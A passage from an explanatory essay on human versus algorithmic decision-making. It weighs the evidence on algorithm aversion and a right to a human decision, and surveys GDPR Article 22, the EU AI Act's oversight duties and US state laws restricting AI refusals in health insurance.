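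A hospital can count some effects of these objections as harms, even if it thinks the objections are mistaken. Patients may avoid a clinic they distrust, and a tenth of respondents in the British liver survey said they would be less likely to donate organs if AI helped to allocate them. But it's hard to put a number on the belief that a person should answer for a death, and someone who holds it may not accept any trade-off. Step 3 is therefore a separate question rather than another number in the formula.

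Giving way to objections can also do harm. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under community pressure, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents could reasonably want someone to check their own pipe whatever a program predicts, but each time workers dig up a sound pipe, another household may wait longer for the replacement it needs.

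### European law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by software if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, such as when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Huq notes that it covers private organisations and some public ones, but not criminal and security investigations.

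Huq describes Article 22 as, on its face, a broad opt-out. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in principle and want any new wording to keep it that way. A prohibition also protects people who don't know that a machine is judging them and so wouldn't know to opt out.

The EU may change Article 22 of the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed amending in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early compromise draft dropped the proposal to weaken the article. A June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the clarification that a company relying on the contract exception could fully automate a decision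 even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should use the least intrusive.

On 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start once the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to have one in February. For now, the 2018 text applies.

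The EU's AI Act lists high-risk AI systems by area of use, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for the listed areas will apply from 2 December 2027, and some other high-risk rules won't apply until 2028. AKOS also confirms that the Act is still based on risk.

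### American laws on refusing care

Several US states have passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions, one of the uses that Americans accept least. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws in 2026 and six that already had them. Washington's law took effect in June, Iowa's in July and Alabama's in October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and the one in Illinois takes effect a year later.

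The laws leave AI different amounts of room:

- Washington lets AI process and approve requests for treatment under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review a request before the insurer can refuse it as medically unnecessary (Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026)).
- Iowa lets AI do the initial review, but not serve as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care (Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*).
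- California reserves the final decision on medical necessity for a licensed clinician, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) explains.
- Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", though insurers may use them for administrative support and to detect fraud, according to a summary by the American Medical Association.

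Most of these laws treat approvals and refusals differently. If a program wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money, but if it wrongly refuses one, a patient may go without care. The review formula supports this distinction. Suppose 2% of approvals and 2% of refusals are wrong, and we rate the harm of a wrongful approval at 100 and that of a wrongful refusal at 10,000. Approvals then score 2 and refusals score 200, so only refusals need review.

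But legislators weren't thinking only about error. The Washington announcement says refusals should be left to physicians because "they've taken an oath to do no harm", a reason that would still apply if the software were more accurate than any doctor.

How much these laws protect patients depends on what the reviewer does. Utah's law requires health professionals who refuse care to use their own medical judgement, "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations", in the words of the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Washington's reviewers must evaluate the specific clinical issues, according to The National Law Review. But PYMNTS reports that many state bills don't specify how thorough the human review has to be. A clinician who signs hundreds of refusals an hour might satisfy a loosely written law without protecting anyone. PYMNTS also cites the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, who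 points out that states can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

### Rules that follow stakes, and none that follow predictability

All of these rules follow stakes in some form, but none makes the need for a human depend on how predictable the machine is.

| Rule | What brings a human in | Depends on stakes? | Depends on how predictable the machine is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Yes | No |
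| EU AI Act | A use on the high-risk list | Yes, judged by area | Not for the list itself |
| Washington and Iowa | A refusal of care | Yes, judged by direction | No |
| Texas | A refusal of care, with AI barred from even a partial role | Yes, judged by direction | No |

Under Article 22, a lender's program needs the same legal justification whether it wrongly rejects one borrower in ten or one in a million. The AI Act deals with predictability once a system is on the list, by requiring its maker to tell users about foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm. That could help a hospital decide which scans to check, but it doesn't affect whether the system needs oversight.

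Legislators have reasons to require human review based on what a decision does rather than on how often the program gets it wrong. Anyone can see whether a letter refuses treatment, but finding out where a program fails takes many tests, and an update may make the results obsolete. A company that wants to spend less on reviewers also has a motive to choose tests that make its program look reliable. But under such a rule, staff may spend as long on cases the program almost never gets wrong as on cases it often gets wrong.

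A regulator could begin by requiring review of every high-stakes decision, then let an organisation stop reviewing a class of cases once independent tests showed very few errors there. Review would resume after each major update until someone had repeated the tests. This would reward companies for making failures easier to foresee, which current laws barely do.

### Is the public's reluctance a mistake?

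Even a boundary that minimises harm may be in the wrong place if people are entitled to a human decision. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), the law professor Cass Sunstein and his coauthor Jared Gaffe worry mainly about the harm. They argue that aversion can do serious damage when it rests on bias or missing information, because people then reject algorithms that would prevent deaths, crimes or needless imprisonment. The damage is greatest if people are most averse where the stakes are highest, as Filiz and colleagues' tragedy of algorithm aversion implies.

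Sunstein and Gaffe list several causes of aversion to algorithms. People may want to keep control, object morally or emotionally to being judged by an algorithm, believe that experts have unique knowledge, not know why algorithms work, or forgive humans more readily for the same mistake. These causes need different responses. Someone who overestimates doctors may change their mind after seeing the doctors' record, but that won't address the concern of someone who wants to make their own medical decisions.

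They accept that aversion to algorithms is reasonable when humans do better, for instance because they have local knowledge, and when people value something besides accuracy, such as taking responsibility for their own lives. But they suspect that some moral objections are mental shortcuts that people haven't thought through. A feeling that only a human should decide on bail may come from a belief that the algorithm leaves out something important. If so, the objection should weaken once people learn which factors the algorithm uses.

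Bail decisions also show why "human only" is an incomplete instruction. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, while the best 10% outperformed the algorithm. Reserving bail decisions for judges would work well if courts could identify those top judges and send them every case, but defendants get whichever judge is on duty.

Other scholars also think the risks of rejecting machines get too little attention. Woods points out in *Robophobia* that nearly all concern about algorithmic decisions is over how algorithms judge people. Sunstein and Reisch (2025) emphasise in *In Praise of Computation* that algorithms, unlike experts, give the same answer to the same case, and are often free of human biases.

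Sunstein and Gaffe suggest overcoming harmful aversion to algorithms by clearly demonstrating what they achieve and making them easy to use, or even the default. Demonstrations give people a reason to change their minds, whereas defaults may change only their behaviour. Bambauer and Risch complain in *Worse Than Human?* (2022) that few critics of algorithms have considered data on what people prefer, but in their experiment the arbitrary starting assignment moved choices by 20 percentage points. An agency that makes a machine the default therefore can't treat high uptake as proof that the public approves.

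### A right to a human decision

The opposing view is that the people affected are entitled to a human decision, even a less accurate one. American courts have partly accepted this view. Huq describes a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges may consider an algorithm's risk score but must decide for themselves whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community.

Huq tests four possible reasons for such a right:

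- **Accuracy.** Humans might make better decisions across the population.
- **Participation and reasons.** The person affected has an interest in taking part and in hearing why.
- **Proper consideration.** A state should decide for reasons and look at each person as an individual.
- **Wider harm.** Machine decisions may have bad effects on society beyond the case in hand.

Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Accuracy supports a human decision only where humans are more accurate. A human official may refuse a benefit based on a form, without meeting the applicant or explaining much, while an agency that uses a machine could invite evidence and give detailed reasons. Like machines, human judges generalise from earlier cases, even when they try to see each person as an individual.

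Huq also argues that the line between human and machine decisions is blurred, because people design and train the machine. The difference is largely in when people take part. This argument fits the defibrillator, but it's a weaker answer for someone who wants a person to consider facts about their life that no designer could have anticipated.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human, and people could enforce it in court. A forecaster is well calibrated, in the ordinary statistical sense, if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Huq thinks the limits on machine decisions should depend on what predictive tools can do, which means using them for frequent decisions with enough past data to learn from, such as hiring, welfare and bail. Of the proposals, this comes closest to basing the boundary on predictability. But calibration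 alone doesn't show which case will go wrong. If a fifth of all patients recover, a program that gives every patient a 20% chance of recovery is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* favours a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. It also suggests that people may one day demand that governments use AI. If they do, a right to a human decision could protect a preference that most people no longer have.

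The strongest reply to Huq and to Sunstein and Gaffe is that accuracy can only be measured against a goal, which somebody has to choose. Sunstein and Gaffe themselves define good performance by a specified goal. Bail decisions, for example, may be about more than predicting who will miss trial. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* describes this mismatch between the prediction and the decision. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They hold that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. If they are right, a machine that predicts missed trials better than a judge may still be worse at deciding bail.

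Defenders of machines can answer that having a human decide doesn't guarantee any of this. Some judges are hurried or prejudiced, and a legal right to a human decision can produce a clerk who approves whatever the screen shows. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed at every purpose he considers, including accuracy and dignity. He thinks the law should strengthen people's agency in other ways, because a human in the loop is no longer enough, but he doesn't propose leaving everything to machines.

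How much weight public opinion deserves also depends on who bears the risk of following it. A patient who turns down a more accurate program for her own scan mostly bears the risk herself, so a hospital has good reason to respect her choice. Banning the program would also impose that risk on patients who would rather have used it. An opt-out is therefore easier to justify than a ban, as long as enough doctors are available for those who opt out. It doesn't work for patients in a coma unless they made the choice in advance.

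Public support carries some weight in the making of rights. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have justified new human rights and identifies broad political support as one criterion, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem the right is meant to solve. Polls provide evidence of political support, but they can't show that a human decision would solve the problem people have in mind.

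### Contesting decisions and citizens' juries

One compromise is to let a machine decide but let people challenge the result. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before taking something from them. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

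A right to contest would direct human attention to cases where the affected person has information the machine lacks. Taylor, for example, knew that the check was wrong. But to use this right, people have to know that a machine was involved and have the time and confidence to complain, so the remaining errors may fall mostly on those least able to challenge them. The right also suits only decisions that someone can reverse, which include refusing a patient's claim but not turning off a ventilator.

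Citizens' juries could help with questions that individual appeals can't settle. Organisers choose perhaps 20 people by lot so that they roughly resemble the population. Over several days the jurors hear evidence, question experts on different sides, discuss what they have heard and make recommendations. This could avoid several weaknesses of polls, because jurors could see the track records of the machine and the doctors, find out who would answer for a mistake, and ask what "human review" would involve.

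Testers can measure how often a program errs, so jurors shouldn't have to guess. Jurors are better placed to judge which mistakes are worse and which decisions people should keep even if more errors result. A hospital might tell them that its program errs in 2% of cases and its doctors in 5%, so keeping the decision for doctors would mean 30 more errors per 1,000 cases. If most jurors then favoured the program, earlier objections probably came from doubts about its accuracy. If most still wanted doctors, the hospital would have good evidence that they object to more than the program's errors. For life support, jurors could also say how many needless months on a ventilator they would accept to avoid one wrongful death.

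Twenty people can't speak for everyone, and a confident juror may sway the others. The organisers influence the result through their choice of experts and questions, so a hospital that wants to install a program shouldn't run the jury alone. Several juries hearing the same evidence separately would show whether the recommendations depend on who the jurors are. An agency would also have to reconvene them when the program changed substantially, since jurors who rejected a program with a 2% error rate might accept one with a 0.1% rate.

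Even a well-run jury can't consent for a particular patient. It could recommend that a hospital let a program advise on withdrawing treatment, and could set safeguards for the minority who object, but someone would still have to find out what the patient would have wanted.
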